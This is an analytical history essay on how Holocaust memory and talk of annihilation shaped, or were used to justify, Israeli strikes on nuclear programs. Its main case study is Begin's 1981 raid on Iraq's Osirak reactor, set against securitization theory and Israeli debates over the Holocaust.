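# Holocaust memory and existential-threat language in Israeli decisions to strike nuclear programs

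## How the Holocaust entered Israeli arguments about security

Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad in 1981 and the Al-Kibar reactor in Syria in 2007. It went to war over Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 and again, alongside the United States, in 2026. Prime ministers from Menachem Begin to Benjamin Netanyahu have justified such attacks by saying that the country faced annihilation, often comparing the threat to the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered some six million Jews. The exception was 2007, when the government said nothing publicly.

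Speaking of annihilation may change what a government decides, or only how it explains the decision. Ministers who believe that a second Holocaust is coming may accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and stop listening to colleagues who propose something slower. Or they may decide on ordinary strategic grounds and invoke the Holocaust afterwards because voters and foreign governments understand it. Speeches alone are not enough to tell which happened, since leaders will say much the same thing whether they believe the comparison or merely find it useful.

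### Existential threats, prevention and preemption

An existential threat is a danger that someone describes as putting the survival of a state, a people or humanity at stake. The term excludes serious harm that the victim would survive. The description may be accurate, but it also affects how people weigh decisions. People may think a small risk justifies bombing a neighbor if their state could be destroyed, but not if the loss would be survivable.

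A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it might use later. The standard example is Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapon then, and Israel wanted to keep it from getting one. A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the striking state believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's surprise attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still argue over how great the danger to Israel was.

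Governments have a reason to blur the line between preemption and prevention, because preemptive self-defense is a long-accepted principle and prevention is not. In 2002 the United States published a security strategy that openly claimed the option of preventive attack. According to *Hitting First* (2020), some critics saw a reckless break with established doctrine, while other commentators presented the strategy as an updated form of preemptive self-defense. Talk of annihilation makes the line easier to blur. If an enemy is certain to use a weapon as soon as he has it, his acquiring it is as bad as his attacking, and a strike years before any attack begins to look like preemption.

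### How a danger becomes an exceptional one

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which this kind of language takes effect. The term comes from Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the central figures of the Copenhagen School. In their definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), a political community comes to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object", which makes it possible to call for urgent and exceptional measures.

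A speaker with some authority, such as a prime minister, first names something that must survive, which the definition calls the "referent object". This is usually the state or the nation, though Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) also lists religious communities, the planet's climate and even single species. The speaker then says that a particular danger threatens the referent object's existence and that normal rules and procedures cannot deal with it, and asks for an exceptional measure, such as a secret operation or a war. The issue becomes securitized only when an audience accepts the claim.

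"Audience" is the least precisely defined part of the theory, since a speaker may have several audiences and they can disagree. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, distinguishes the moral support an audience may give from the formal mandate a speaker needs in order to act. Its example is Tony Blair, who in 2003 failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but won Parliament's agreement and went to war. The division is even sharper for an air raid that depends on surprise, because ministers and security chiefs have to agree beforehand, while voters hear about it after the aircraft have returned.

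An attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival can fail because the audience does not believe the threat, or because it believes the threat but still refuses the measure. For the Copenhagen School, an attempt succeeds when emergency action follows and breaks free of the usual rules, a requirement that other scholars dispute. Success does not mean that the threat was averted, as Floyd explains in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*. People who accept the threat can also disagree about the remedy. In *When securitisation fails and succeeds at the same time*, Dieudonné (2024) found that American supporters and opponents of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on the same account of the Iranian danger. Supporters called the agreement a peace initiative, while opponents called it a historic blunder.

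This process can happen more than once. *Securitization climax*, a study of Israeli policy toward Iran, describes a threat that Israelis first took up in the 1990s and how leaders intensified their warnings about it between 2009 and 2012 to justify stronger measures.

The founders of the theory were vague about how to recognize acceptance. One proposal in the literature is to treat a change of policy as the sign. For Israeli strikes this would be circular, because if the strike is the proof that ministers accepted the threat, their acceptance cannot also explain the strike. Evidence of acceptance has to come from other sources, such as votes, minutes, memoirs and the objections of people who were in the room.

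### What analogies do to the person using them

Securitization concerns a speaker's effect on an audience, but an analogy may also influence the speaker, even one who never says it aloud. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) examined how American officials used Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu when they decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use such comparisons to think, not just to decorate their speeches. They use them to work out what kind of situation they are in, how much is at stake and what to do. They also use them to help judge whether an option would work, whether it is morally right and what its dangers are.

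At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war came a year later anyway. An official who sees a present adversary as Hitler at Munich immediately concludes that the adversary wants conquest, that concessions will encourage him, and that using force now will be less destructive than using it later. The official therefore rules out negotiation before anyone has looked at the terms on offer.

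Arguments from historical analogy are weakest in their choice of precedent. Khong found that policymakers tend to pick a case for its surface resemblance and then keep it despite contrary evidence. According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, reasoning by analogy has the same flaws whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding to invade Iraq.

A Holocaust analogy is any claim that a present enemy, danger or choice resembles those of the Nazi period. The difference in power is the hardest to reconcile with such an analogy. Aronson (2009), in *The Holocaust and Israel's Domestic, Foreign and Security Policy*, points out that the Jews of Europe were helpless against Hitler, whereas Israel has nuclear weapons and could obliterate any attacker. Whether this difference defeats the analogy depends on the enemy, because the threat of retaliation deters only those who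 want to avoid being destroyed.

### Ben-Gurion, the Eichmann trial and the scientists in Egypt

The Holocaust had little place in public debate during Israel's first decade. Lustick (2017), in *The Holocaust in Israeli Political Culture*, notes that survivors made up about a third of the Jewish population, some 350,000 people, yet schoolbooks had almost nothing on the subject. David Ben-Gurion, who led the country for most of the years to 1963, spoke at a Holocaust memorial event only once. Lustick explains the later change by shifts in the relative strength of four competing "constructions" of the Holocaust, or ways of saying what it had shown and what Jews should do about it. Traces of all four go back to the 1940s.

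Ben-Gurion's governments relied on two of these constructions. Lustick calls one the Zionist proof-text, in which the murder of European Jewry confirmed the long-standing Zionist claim that Jews without a state and an army were defenseless. Official ceremonies gave the most prominence to the ghetto fighters, and many Israelis looked down on the mass of the victims for not having fought. He calls the other the wasting asset. It treated foreign guilt and sympathy as a resource that would run out, and the leadership meant to use it first to win statehood and then to obtain reparations from West Germany. The proof-text is an argument for having an army, but neither construction offers much guidance on when to use it.

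Aronson goes further and writes that Israel under Ben-Gurion "refused to conflate" the lessons of the Holocaust with present policy. His evidence is largely that Ben-Gurion saw no justification for a preventive war until 1956, even when Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, blockaded the Suez Canal and the Straits of Tiran. Ben-Gurion joined the attack on Egypt that year only after France had become an unofficial ally and talks on French nuclear equipment had begun. Lustick, however, notes that Ben-Gurion repeatedly equated Arabs with Nazis and described Nasser as a new Hitler. The restraint Aronson describes therefore applied more to military action than to language, and the 1950s are an early case of Israeli leadership using Holocaust comparisons without launching a preventive war.

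Even strategy was not entirely separate from Holocaust memory. By Aronson's own account, Ben-Gurion concluded from the Holocaust that Israel should expect to stand alone, could not survive a single defeat, and would need unconventional deterrence in the long run. This reasoning led Israel to build the nuclear facility at Dimona, before later leaders cited the memory of the Holocaust as a reason to destroy other countries' reactors.

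The trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the transport of Jews to the death camps, changed how Israelis saw the victims. Israeli agents seized him in Argentina on Ben-Gurion's orders, and from April 1961 a Jerusalem court heard many survivors testify, live on the radio. Ben-Gurion wanted the trial to teach Zionist principles. Survivors' organizations, and in a different way the philosopher Hannah Arendt, hoped it would teach what Lustick calls the human rights object lesson, in which the Holocaust warns every people against persecution and against standing by while others are persecuted. Israeli listeners who had asked why the victims did not resist began to think that they themselves would have died in the same way.

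In *Trauma and the Making of Israel's Security*, Starman argues that the trial helped the survivors but traumatized the wider Jewish public, because it identified with them. Lustick instead thinks the memory took its present form through political competition, and largely through results that nobody had intended. If Starman is right, talk of annihilation is partly a symptom of trauma, and some leaders may be unable to see a threat in any other way. On Lustick's account, politicians had a choice of lessons and promoted the ones that suited them.

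Politicians soon applied the comparison to a weapons program. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that German and Austrian scientists were building missiles and unconventional weapons in Egypt. Its director, Isser Harel, campaigned in the press with arguments drawn from the Holocaust, and Begin, then leader of the opposition, accused Ben-Gurion of collaborating with the enemy for the sake of German aid. Ben-Gurion, whose army was secretly receiving military assistance from West Germany, refused to blame the West German government. Israeli Military Intelligence established shortly afterward that the missiles had neither unconventional warheads nor guidance systems. By then the affair had badly hurt Ben-Gurion, and together with American pressure over Dimona, it contributed to his resignation in June 1963.

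Under his successor, Levi Eshkol, Israeli politicians disagreed about what protection against another Holocaust required. Supporters of deterrence reasoned that Israel's neighbors would have to tolerate a state that could inflict unbearable losses on them. Ahdut ha-Avoda, a nationalist left-wing party in Eshkol's coalition, preferred a doctrine of striking first with conventional forces. It worried about American and perhaps Soviet opposition to the nuclear program, and it doubted that deterrence would work on Arab leaders whose behavior it considered irrational. The judgment about irrationality mattered most to the argument, because someone who expects an enemy to accept his own destruction in order to destroy Israel will see little use in deterrence and will turn to prevention.

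### May 1967 and October 1973

In May 1967 Nasser sent his army into Sinai, ordered out the United Nations force separating Egypt and Israel, and closed the Straits of Tiran again, while leaders in several Arab capitals threatened to destroy Israel. Eshkol held back for about three weeks, hoping Washington would reopen the straits. His halting radio address deepened the alarm. Israelis said the world was preparing to abandon the Jews again. Under this pressure, Eshkol gave up the defense ministry to Moshe Dayan, a former chief of staff, and brought Begin into the cabinet. Within days Israel attacked and destroyed the Egyptian air force.

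The 1967 crisis is the best evidence from before 1981 that fear of annihilation can alter a decision. The public pressed a reluctant prime minister, Eshkol, until he lost control of the choice, which is the reverse of the influence that securitization theory describes. Lustick believes that Dayan's appointment made war inevitable, and that Eshkol's caution now looks wise, since many historians doubt that Israel was in as much danger as people imagined. Starman makes a similar argument from the gap between the dread beforehand and the size of the victory. That gap proves less than it seems to, because nobody in May could know how the war would go in June. Israel also had reasons for war unrelated to the Holocaust, including an illegal blockade and an economy left idle by mobilization. Aronson attributes the cabinet's long hesitation to a fear that Egypt would answer an Israeli first strike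 by bombing Dimona.

The 1967 victory replaced the fear with euphoria for six years. Then, in October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise, and Israel's losses came to more than three times those of 1967. Dayan panicked early in the fighting, and Lustick writes, without giving a source, that Dayan recommended using Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel recovered and inflicted heavier losses than it suffered, but the public experienced the war as a defeat. Aronson argues that deterrence succeeded, because the Israeli bomb was part of the reason the Arab offensive stayed limited. Few Israelis saw it that way at the time, and many concluded that no amount of military strength guaranteed survival.

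### The version that prevailed

These events favored the last of Lustick's constructions, which he calls the template for Jewish life. In this view, the Holocaust shows that hostility to Jews is permanent, lies beneath the surface everywhere, and may turn murderous again, so a Jew who trusts in the goodwill of others is a fool. In Lustick's account, the template gained strength with each event. The Eichmann trial led Israelis to identify with the victims, and in May 1967 they saw their state in the victims' position. The 1973 war made that feeling last. The 1977 election then brought to power Menachem Begin, the politician who had used the template longest.

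Begin had lost his family in the Holocaust. "The Holocaust lives within me," he told an interviewer in 1977. He had also built a career on it. He led a violent campaign against German reparations in the early 1950s, and at an election rally in Safed in 1969 he devoted nearly his whole speech to Jewish isolation and to Arab threats that he called identical to those of the Nazis. Most of his listeners were Mizrahim, Jews from the Middle East and North Africa, and Lustick argues that the comparison drew them into a common identity with the victims and helped Begin win their votes. When he said in June 1981 that the raid on Osirak had prevented another Holocaust, he was using language he had used for decades. He had both personal and political reasons to speak this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could separate them.

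Lustick writes that the template became dominant in the 1980s. In a 2009 survey he cites, 98.1% of Israeli Jews named remembering the Holocaust as a guiding principle of their lives, more than named any other principle. The liberal newspaper *Haaretz* averaged 132 references to the Holocaust a month in 2007 and 2008, compared with 140 to the Israeli–Arab conflict. Meir Dagan, who directed the Mossad from 2002 to 2011, had a picture on his office wall of his grandfather, seconds before his death, kneeling before an SS officer. The object lesson was the least successful of the four. In the 1970s, the Ministry of Education rejected a universalist textbook as "too revolutionary".

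The figures show how present the Holocaust is in Israeli life. They are weaker evidence of what Israelis take it to mean, since a person who lives by remembering it could hold any of the four constructions. Lustick's claim that one of them dominates depends on his reading of speeches, school trips and ceremonies. He also has a political case to make, that the template helps explain why Israel has not reached a negotiated settlement with the Palestinians. Aronson is no more detached, and writes with open scorn about Israeli scholars who want the country to dwell less on the Holocaust.

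Lustick argues that ambitious politicians cannot contradict the template without hurting their careers. If he is right, a minister's talk of annihilation is weak evidence of how he will vote, because everyone has to talk that way.

### What to ask of each decision

Quotations alone cannot show whether Holocaust memory influenced a decision to strike or was only used to explain it afterward. One also has to know who spoke of annihilation, to whom, and when. A warning to ministers in a closed room before the vote might have shaped the decision, but a speech to reporters after the raid is at most evidence of what the speaker had been thinking.

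An official who had the same memories and had seen the same intelligence, but still opposed the strike, is evidence that the Holocaust comparison did not compel anyone to support it. The way colleagues treated him shows how open the debate was. The alternatives to a strike are the hardest part of the debate to reconstruct. Diplomacy, sabotage, foreign pressure, deterrence and waiting were each available in some form at some point. When one of them was dropped, it matters whether somebody had shown that it would fail or it had come to look like appeasement.

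## Begin and the Osirak reactor, 1980 to 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the mid-1970s. It had first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, the type that had produced plutonium for France's bombs. France refused and offered a copy of Osiris, a large research reactor near Paris. Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, a history of the intelligence work before the raid, describes two ways Iraq could have used the reactor to make a weapon. Iraqi engineers could irradiate natural uranium in it and extract plutonium, though less than a gas-graphite reactor would have produced. They could also divert the fuel itself, about 13 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, which is close to what a bomb requires. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspection, and Iraq and France both described the project as peaceful research.

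Israel objected to the reactor from the start. Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, lists Israeli officials' approaches to France from April 1975 onward, and the French answers hardly varied. In 1977 and 1978 the Israeli ambassador urged France to substitute a new fuel called Caramel, whose uranium was not enriched enough for a bomb. French officials replied that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had not ordered it. According to Israel Defense, Israeli experts also had little faith in Caramel, because it would not be ready before the reactor started up and would not prevent plutonium production.

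Italy was selling Iraq a "hot cell", a shielded laboratory for extracting the plutonium. Yitzhak Shamir, Israel's foreign minister, sent his Italian counterpart a handwritten appeal in July 1980, without result. In April 1979 intruders had blown up the reactor core in a French plant before it could be shipped, and in June 1980 the head of Iraq's nuclear program had been beaten to death in a Paris hotel. The French suspected the Mossad both times, according to *Attack*, Time magazine's reconstruction of the raid.

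### The appeal to Carter

On 17 July 1980 Menachem Begin, who had recently left the hospital, asked the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to come to his home. Lewis described the meeting and what followed in a secret cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), which he sent two days after the raid because he feared the new administration in Washington did not know the history. Begin talked only about Iraq. He asked Lewis to send President Jimmy Carter an "emotional personal message" urging him to do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium before it was too late. Lewis added his own warning that unless Washington could change French policy and reassure the Israelis, they would probably act alone, perhaps within six months, and he would not rule out an air strike.

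On 25 July a senior French official told American diplomats confidentially that France had chemically altered the uranium to make it useless for weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). The official said France faced a dilemma because it could not describe some of its precautions. It is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. The alteration would have addressed the fear that Iraq might divert the fuel, but not that it might make plutonium.

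Lewis brought Begin the American reply on 22 August. Begin was not reassured. He said he was highly suspicious of French motives and ended by saying, "Israel does not intend to rely on promises." He asked several more times that summer whether there was news, and Lewis, by his own account, could only stall. In late September the embassy reported signs that Israel was tempted to bomb the reactor under cover of the new war between Iran and Iraq. The next day two Iranian jets attacked the reactor. They did little damage, but the French and Italian technicians left for several months. Lewis later concluded that Israel had planned a strike and called it off because the Iranians attacked first.

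Lewis and Begin discussed the reactor for the last time on 17 December. Carter had lost the election, and the White House had become reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons Lewis could not work out. Lewis urged Washington to let him brief Begin every two or three months and to warn the incoming administration. Washington did neither effectively. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* suggests that Begin, who thought Ronald Reagan was sympathetic to Israel, took the silence as consent.

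### The argument inside the government

One powerful opponent, the defense minister Ezer Weizman, had already left the cabinet. He chose the option of an air strike early in 1980 but then suspended it, and he resigned that May over serious disagreements with Begin. Begin took over the ministry and told the air force to resume its preparations. Ford thinks that combining the two jobs reduced the dissent the cabinet heard.

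The ministerial committee on defense debated a raid in the autumn of 1980, after an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Time names three ministers who opposed the raid: Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister; Yosef Burg, the interior minister; and Zevulun Hammer, the education minister. They expected it to damage relations with the United States. Other doubters worried about the new peace with Egypt, and some believed experts who thought the reactor was unsuitable for making a bomb. Shamir and Ariel Sharon, then minister of agriculture, supported Begin.

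Ford describes two cabinet meetings that October. At the first, on 14 October, Begin favored force but wanted more talks with the French and the Americans. Then Israel's ambassador in Washington reported that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting, where he asked for and got a decision in principle to destroy the reactor. The ambassador's figure may have been too high, since other accounts put that summer's French delivery at about 12.5 kilograms.

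Yehoshua Saguy, who headed military intelligence, argued for more time. He thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon. He did not object to someone else destroying the reactor, and at the start of the Iran–Iraq war he had publicly urged the Iranians to bomb it. He was concerned about the consequences for Israel. Military intelligence warned ministers in a paper that Washington might respond with an arms embargo, according to Begin Center Diary's *1981 / 2012; Begin / Netanyahu* (2012), which reprints an Israeli news report.

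Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, also opposed the strike, according to the same report. His position is less clear, because the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes that he told Begin in October 1980 that sabotage and assassination could not stop the program and that only an air strike would. Hofi may have believed that only bombing would work and still thought it a mistake.

Begin responded to Saguy's objection by acting on the shortest estimate of when Iraq would have a bomb. Estimates ranged from one or two years to five or ten, as *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) also notes. Planning for the worst case is reasonable when underestimating the threat could destroy the country, but it leaves an intelligence chief with a longer estimate little influence, however good his evidence.

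Begin worked harder to persuade Yadin and Burg. The Jerusalem Post's *The Begin Doctrine* (2021), an article by a fellow of the Menachem Begin Heritage Center, describes how he brought them into a private meeting with the chief of staff and the air force commander, after which both ministers agreed to the raid. The officers could speak with authority about whether the raid would succeed, but the objection had been about how Washington would react, and they presumably knew no more about that than the ministers did.

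The Jerusalem Post article describes the cabinet's decision as unanimous, while the report in Begin Center Diary says one minister held out. Neither account matches the October 1980 vote, in which the cabinet approved the attack ten to six. David Ivry, the air force commander, recalled that the security cabinet and then the full cabinet approved it in principle, and that detailed briefings followed. The unanimous decision must have come at the end of this process, because Yadin and Burg had already changed their minds. The vote with one holdout was probably also late, perhaps in the security cabinet. But neither source gives a date, and they may describe the same vote, with one of them wrong about the result.

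The October vote is the more useful evidence, because six ministers voted against Begin even though he was telling them that the country's survival was at stake. His warnings had not made opposition impossible. The opposition then shrank over the winter and spring, as far as is known through private persuasion.

### What Begin said before the raid

The political scientist Karl Mueller found that the ministers for and against the raid differed mainly over how severe the international consequences would be. At a meeting with American Jews in May 1981, Begin listed what he considered the main lessons of the Holocaust. He said Jews should believe an enemy who says he wants to destroy them, and should never "pause to wonder what the world will think or say."

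This is the clearest link between Holocaust memory and the substance of the cabinet's debate. Yadin, Burg and Hammer were asking how the world, or at least Washington, would react. Begin's lesson was that ministers should disregard that reaction, however harsh. If Holocaust memory changed the outcome, it probably did so through the weight Begin gave to foreign opinion, and much less through anyone's estimate of what Iraqi engineers could do.

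There is less evidence of what Begin told the cabinet than popular accounts suggest, and most of it comes from Moshe Nissim, one of the ministers. Nissim later wrote in a book on the raid that the memory of the six million "remained before [Begin's] eyes throughout all the discussions". Here Nissim was describing Begin's state of mind as he understood it, not quoting him. Nissim also wrote that Begin stressed that the raid would save thousands of Israeli children from the "Butcher of Baghdad", meaning Saddam Hussein.

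An aide recalled driving past a playground with Begin in the days before the decision, when Begin asked aloud, "Can I ignore the fate of little Sara-le and Moshe-le?" The Jerusalem Post article argues that the Yiddish forms of the names show that the Holocaust weighed on him. That is plausible, since Begin came from Poland and the Nazis had murdered his parents and brother, but the remark itself is about Israeli children and an Iraqi bomb.

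Nissim and the aide both gave their accounts after Begin's public speeches had fixed how people would remember the decision. Lewis's cable, written closer to the events, summarizes the case Begin made in private over the second half of 1980 and does not mention the Holocaust. Begin may well have spoken of it, and Lewis may have left it out because the cable was about policy. But the argument Lewis thought Washington needed to understand was about risk to the state.

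### The raid and the explanation for it

Begin told the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, about the plan in December 1980. He later scheduled the raid for 10 May 1981, the day of the French presidential election. Peres wrote to him by hand that day, asking him to call it off. *When Armageddon loomed* (Avner, 2006) gives the text. Peres called the Israeli deadlines unrealistic, hinted that France could replace the fuel, and warned that an act meant to prevent disaster might become a catalyst for it. He also expected François Mitterrand, a fellow Socialist who won the election that day, to restrict French nuclear exports. Begin postponed the raid.

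On Sunday 7 June eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than ninety seconds, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Begin had summoned the cabinet to his home, where he told them the aircraft were approaching Baghdad. The ministers had approved the operation but left the date to Begin, Shamir and the senior generals.

As they waited in the study, Begin handed Yehuda Avner, a diplomat on his staff, a Mossad profile that described Saddam as a megalomaniac who would be ready to use a nuclear weapon early, "even in the awareness that retaliation might follow". The case for bombing depended on this judgment, because without it Israel might have relied on its own nuclear weapons to deter him. The French ambassador to Israel had made a similar argument to Shamir in July 1980, saying that it would be lunacy for Iraq to acquire a bomb, since using one on Israel would kill many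 thousands of Arabs. Israel's chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, had no patience with such reasoning. Three days after the raid, he wrote in *Letter from Israeli General Rafael Eitan to South African Minister Magnus Malan* (1981) that Israel would not "allow these crazy Arabs to possess nuclear weapons".

Avner published his account 25 years later, and at least one part of it looks reconstructed. He writes that Begin telephoned Lewis before the aircraft had landed and argued with him at length about self-defense. But Lewis's report from that evening, quoted by the Wilson Center, records a short message at 7:40 p.m. that mentioned all the planes were home. Avner's account is therefore better evidence for the mood in the room and the documents he was shown than for anyone's exact words.

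Military intelligence recommended blaming the attack on Iranian aircraft to spare Israel diplomatic trouble. Begin refused, and later explained his decision by asking, "What are we, thieves in the night?" Israel announced the attack on 8 June. The Government of Israel's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) said that the reactor was "designed to produce atomic bombs" and that Israel would be their target.

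Begin went much further at a press conference the next day. He read out an Iraqi statement, which he said came from a Baghdad newspaper, that the reactor was meant for use "against the Zionist enemy" and not against Iran. He said Iraq would soon have been able to make three to five bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. If Israel had stayed passive, he said, "Another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people." Time reported that he also asked that week whether people had not heard of the one and a half million Jewish children thrown into the gas chambers.

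Begin's reference to Zyklon B, the gas used in the death camps, helped him explain why the raid could not wait. According to the account of the press conference in Time's *Attack*, he said that the reactor would have started up in July or September, and that bombing it after that would have released a wave of radioactivity over Baghdad and hurt hundreds of thousands of innocent people. Radioactivity, he said, "is also a poison", like the gas. In this comparison, the people at risk were Iraqis, and Israeli bombs would have released the poison. Begin said that he would never have proposed a raid under those conditions.

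Begin also rebuked France and Italy, saying they "should have remembered the Jewish tragedy" before selling nuclear technology to Iraq, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA). JTA also reported an understanding in Israel that Begin's letter to Reagan made the same argument as the press conference.

The theme of murdered children appears both before and after the raid. Beforehand, Begin expressed it as a worry about Israeli children, alongside an argument about risk and timing that he made to the Americans for months. He spoke of gas chambers, Zyklon B and a second Holocaust only in the days afterward, when he had to convince reporters, voters and Reagan. This most vivid language cannot have influenced the ministers, who had voted long before, though it may have expressed convictions that had influenced Begin.

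Begin's attempt at securitization persuaded his cabinet but not foreign governments, including Israel's allies, who objected after the reactor had been destroyed. Reagan suspended a delivery of F-16s, and the United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning the raid. Israel's Foreign Ministry answered in its *Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft to Israel* (1981) that the country had defended itself against "threats to its very existence". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, rejected that argument in a letter from 10 Downing Street (1981), pointing out that Iraq had not engaged in active hostilities with Israel for some years. Reagan lifted the suspension in August.

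### "Once you accept his premise"

Lewis sent his long cable on the evening of 9 June. He thought the raid could hardly have come at a worse moment for American diplomacy, and he was not trying to defend it. He suspected that Begin had chosen the date partly to warn Syria about the missiles it had moved into Lebanon, and thought the Israeli election due on 30 June might also have played a part. Yet he took Begin's main argument seriously. He wrote that Begin's claim that Israel had only a very narrow window in which to strike had credibility "once you accept his premise". Lewis described the premise as the belief that Iraq might be able to make nuclear weapons in one to three years, and that this was "an unacceptable risk" for Israel.

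The argument about timing was that the remaining fuel was nearly due and Israel had to strike before technicians installed it. Once they did, the reactor would start operating, and bombing it would spread radioactive fallout. Lewis understood that American intelligence shared the Israeli view of how close the reactor was to starting, so he did not dispute the timetable.

But this argument shows only that Israel would soon lose the option of a raid. Someone who thought an Iraqi bomb was dangerous but unlikely, or one Israel could live with, could accept every step without concluding that Israel should attack. That conclusion depends on the word "unacceptable" in the premise.

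The American talking points for the December meeting show that little of the disagreement concerned facts. Lewis told Begin that the United States had "no hard evidence that Iraq intends to build nuclear weapons", but added in the same sentence that the pace and scope of the program exceeded Iraq's apparent needs, and that Washington believed the program was meant to give Iraq's government an option for the future. He also said that the two countries' experts basically agreed about the state of Iraqi technology and differed only slightly about when Iraq could explode a device. Washington nonetheless concluded that attacking the reactor would be a severe setback to peace in the region, and it preferred to keep pressing France and Italy. Ford attributes the difference to a superpower's concern for the international system as a whole and a small state's concern for its survival.

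The premise also ruled out the alternatives. Altered fuel, inspections, a friendlier French president and Saguy's estimate of five to ten years were all reasons to think the danger smaller or more distant, but none could eliminate it. Calling a risk to the state's survival unacceptable lowers the threshold probability, the lowest chance of catastrophe at which a strike seems justified. If that threshold is close to zero, an opponent of the strike has to prove that the catastrophe will not happen, which no diplomat or intelligence officer can do. Begin therefore did not need to show that Peres was wrong about Mitterrand, because Peres could offer only another promise.

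Begin had grounds for his premise. Iraq had fought in the Arab wars against Israel and refused to sign an armistice. Ford quotes a 1975 interview in which Saddam described the agreement with France as the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon. It was reasonable to fear such a regime and to doubt French assurances about a reactor that seemed far more than Iraq needed. Lewis observed, however, that Begin had held the premise from their first conversation in July 1980. The diplomatic reports and shared intelligence he received in the following months apparently changed only his sense of how much time remained.

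An Israeli leader could have reached the premise without drawing on the Holocaust, by looking at the country's size and Saddam's character, as Eitan seems to have done. The Holocaust gave Begin a reason to take the enemy's threats literally and another to ignore the likely reaction abroad. Together, these reasons made it easy for him to call the risk unacceptable and unlikely that any assurance would have changed his mind.

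The government turned the decision into a general rule, which soon became known as the Begin Doctrine. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid as a young pilot and later headed military intelligence, defines it in *The Begin Doctrine* (2018) as the principle that hostile countries that call for Israel's destruction must not be allowed to develop a nuclear military capability they could use against it. In his announcement, Begin promised that "under no circumstances" would Israel let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people, and he described the raid as a precedent for future governments. The rule is based on an enemy's hostility and capability, not on how likely the enemy is to use a weapon or whether deterrence might work.

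### Reactions to the Holocaust language

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Israelis who accepted the right to strike. Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff who spoke for the Labor Party on the raid, told JTA that using American-made aircraft was fully within Israel's right to self-defense. But he thought Begin had exaggerated how close the reactor was to completion and that the raid could have waited. He also protested against what he called Begin's "hysterical use of the threat of a holocaust". Gur said that a month or so earlier, Begin had been warning of a holocaust of the Christians in Lebanon. Begin would use such comparisons in Lebanon again in 1982.

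Gur said that he had to "walk on hot coals" when criticizing the government, because friends and enemies abroad were attacking Israel at the same time. Peres fared worse, because Begin announced on the radio that Peres had advised against the operation. When Peres replied that he had objected only to the date, Begin released his private letter. Begin had described the letter accurately, since it asked him to desist and gave reasons unrelated to the French election. But because Begin had also told the public that the raid had saved Israel from destruction, a confidential warning about timetables and consequences now looked like a willingness to let the country be destroyed. Any politician who received secret advance notice of a later strike could conclude that it was risky to put doubts in writing.

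A week after the raid, some 6,000 Holocaust survivors from 28 countries gathered in Jerusalem, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The raid and the Holocaust*. Begin told them at the Western Wall that Israel would never allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction for use against the Jewish people, then walked to the wall and wept. Many speakers recalled that the world had failed to stop the genocide and refused to take in refugees.

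Samuel Pisar, a French lawyer who had survived Auschwitz and was freed by Allied soldiers at sixteen, spoke at a memorial for the murdered children. He said that Israel showed "an understandable psychosis about security" when it saw a nuclear plant in its region as a new gas chamber, but warned that this could become "suicidal paranoia" if every threat automatically led to a military strike. Like Begin, Pisar remembered the Holocaust, and he accepted that this memory explained Israel's fear but denied that it settled when to use force.

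The newspaper reported that many foreign observers were tired of Begin's constant references to the Holocaust, and that some considered them a tasteless bid for sympathy or an election tactic. It added that young Israelis, whose schools had taught them that Jews fight back, were often annoyed to be reminded of the millions who had died. The article itself treated Begin's feeling as real, but argued that the policy he drew from it could lead to overkill and leave Israel more isolated from the Americans who armed it.

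### What the raid did to Iraq's weapons effort

Begin's case rested on what Iraq would have done with the reactor, which specialists still dispute. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the damaged building in December 1982, later said that collecting enough plutonium there for a weapon would have taken decades. Roger Richter, a former international inspector, told the US Senate in 1981 that the safeguards covered only part of the Iraqi installation, but his former agency replied that he had never inspected Osirak.

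The more damaging criticism is that the raid set off a covert nuclear weapons program where none had existed before, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from newly available Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). In her account, Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build a weapon without a firm decision to do so. After the raid, Saddam gave the effort money and political backing. The loss of the reactor forced his scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but Iraq was still close to a weapons capability a decade later. Fields (2025) writes that nonproliferation experts believe the program went underground after the raid, and Ford concluded that the attack may have strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb.

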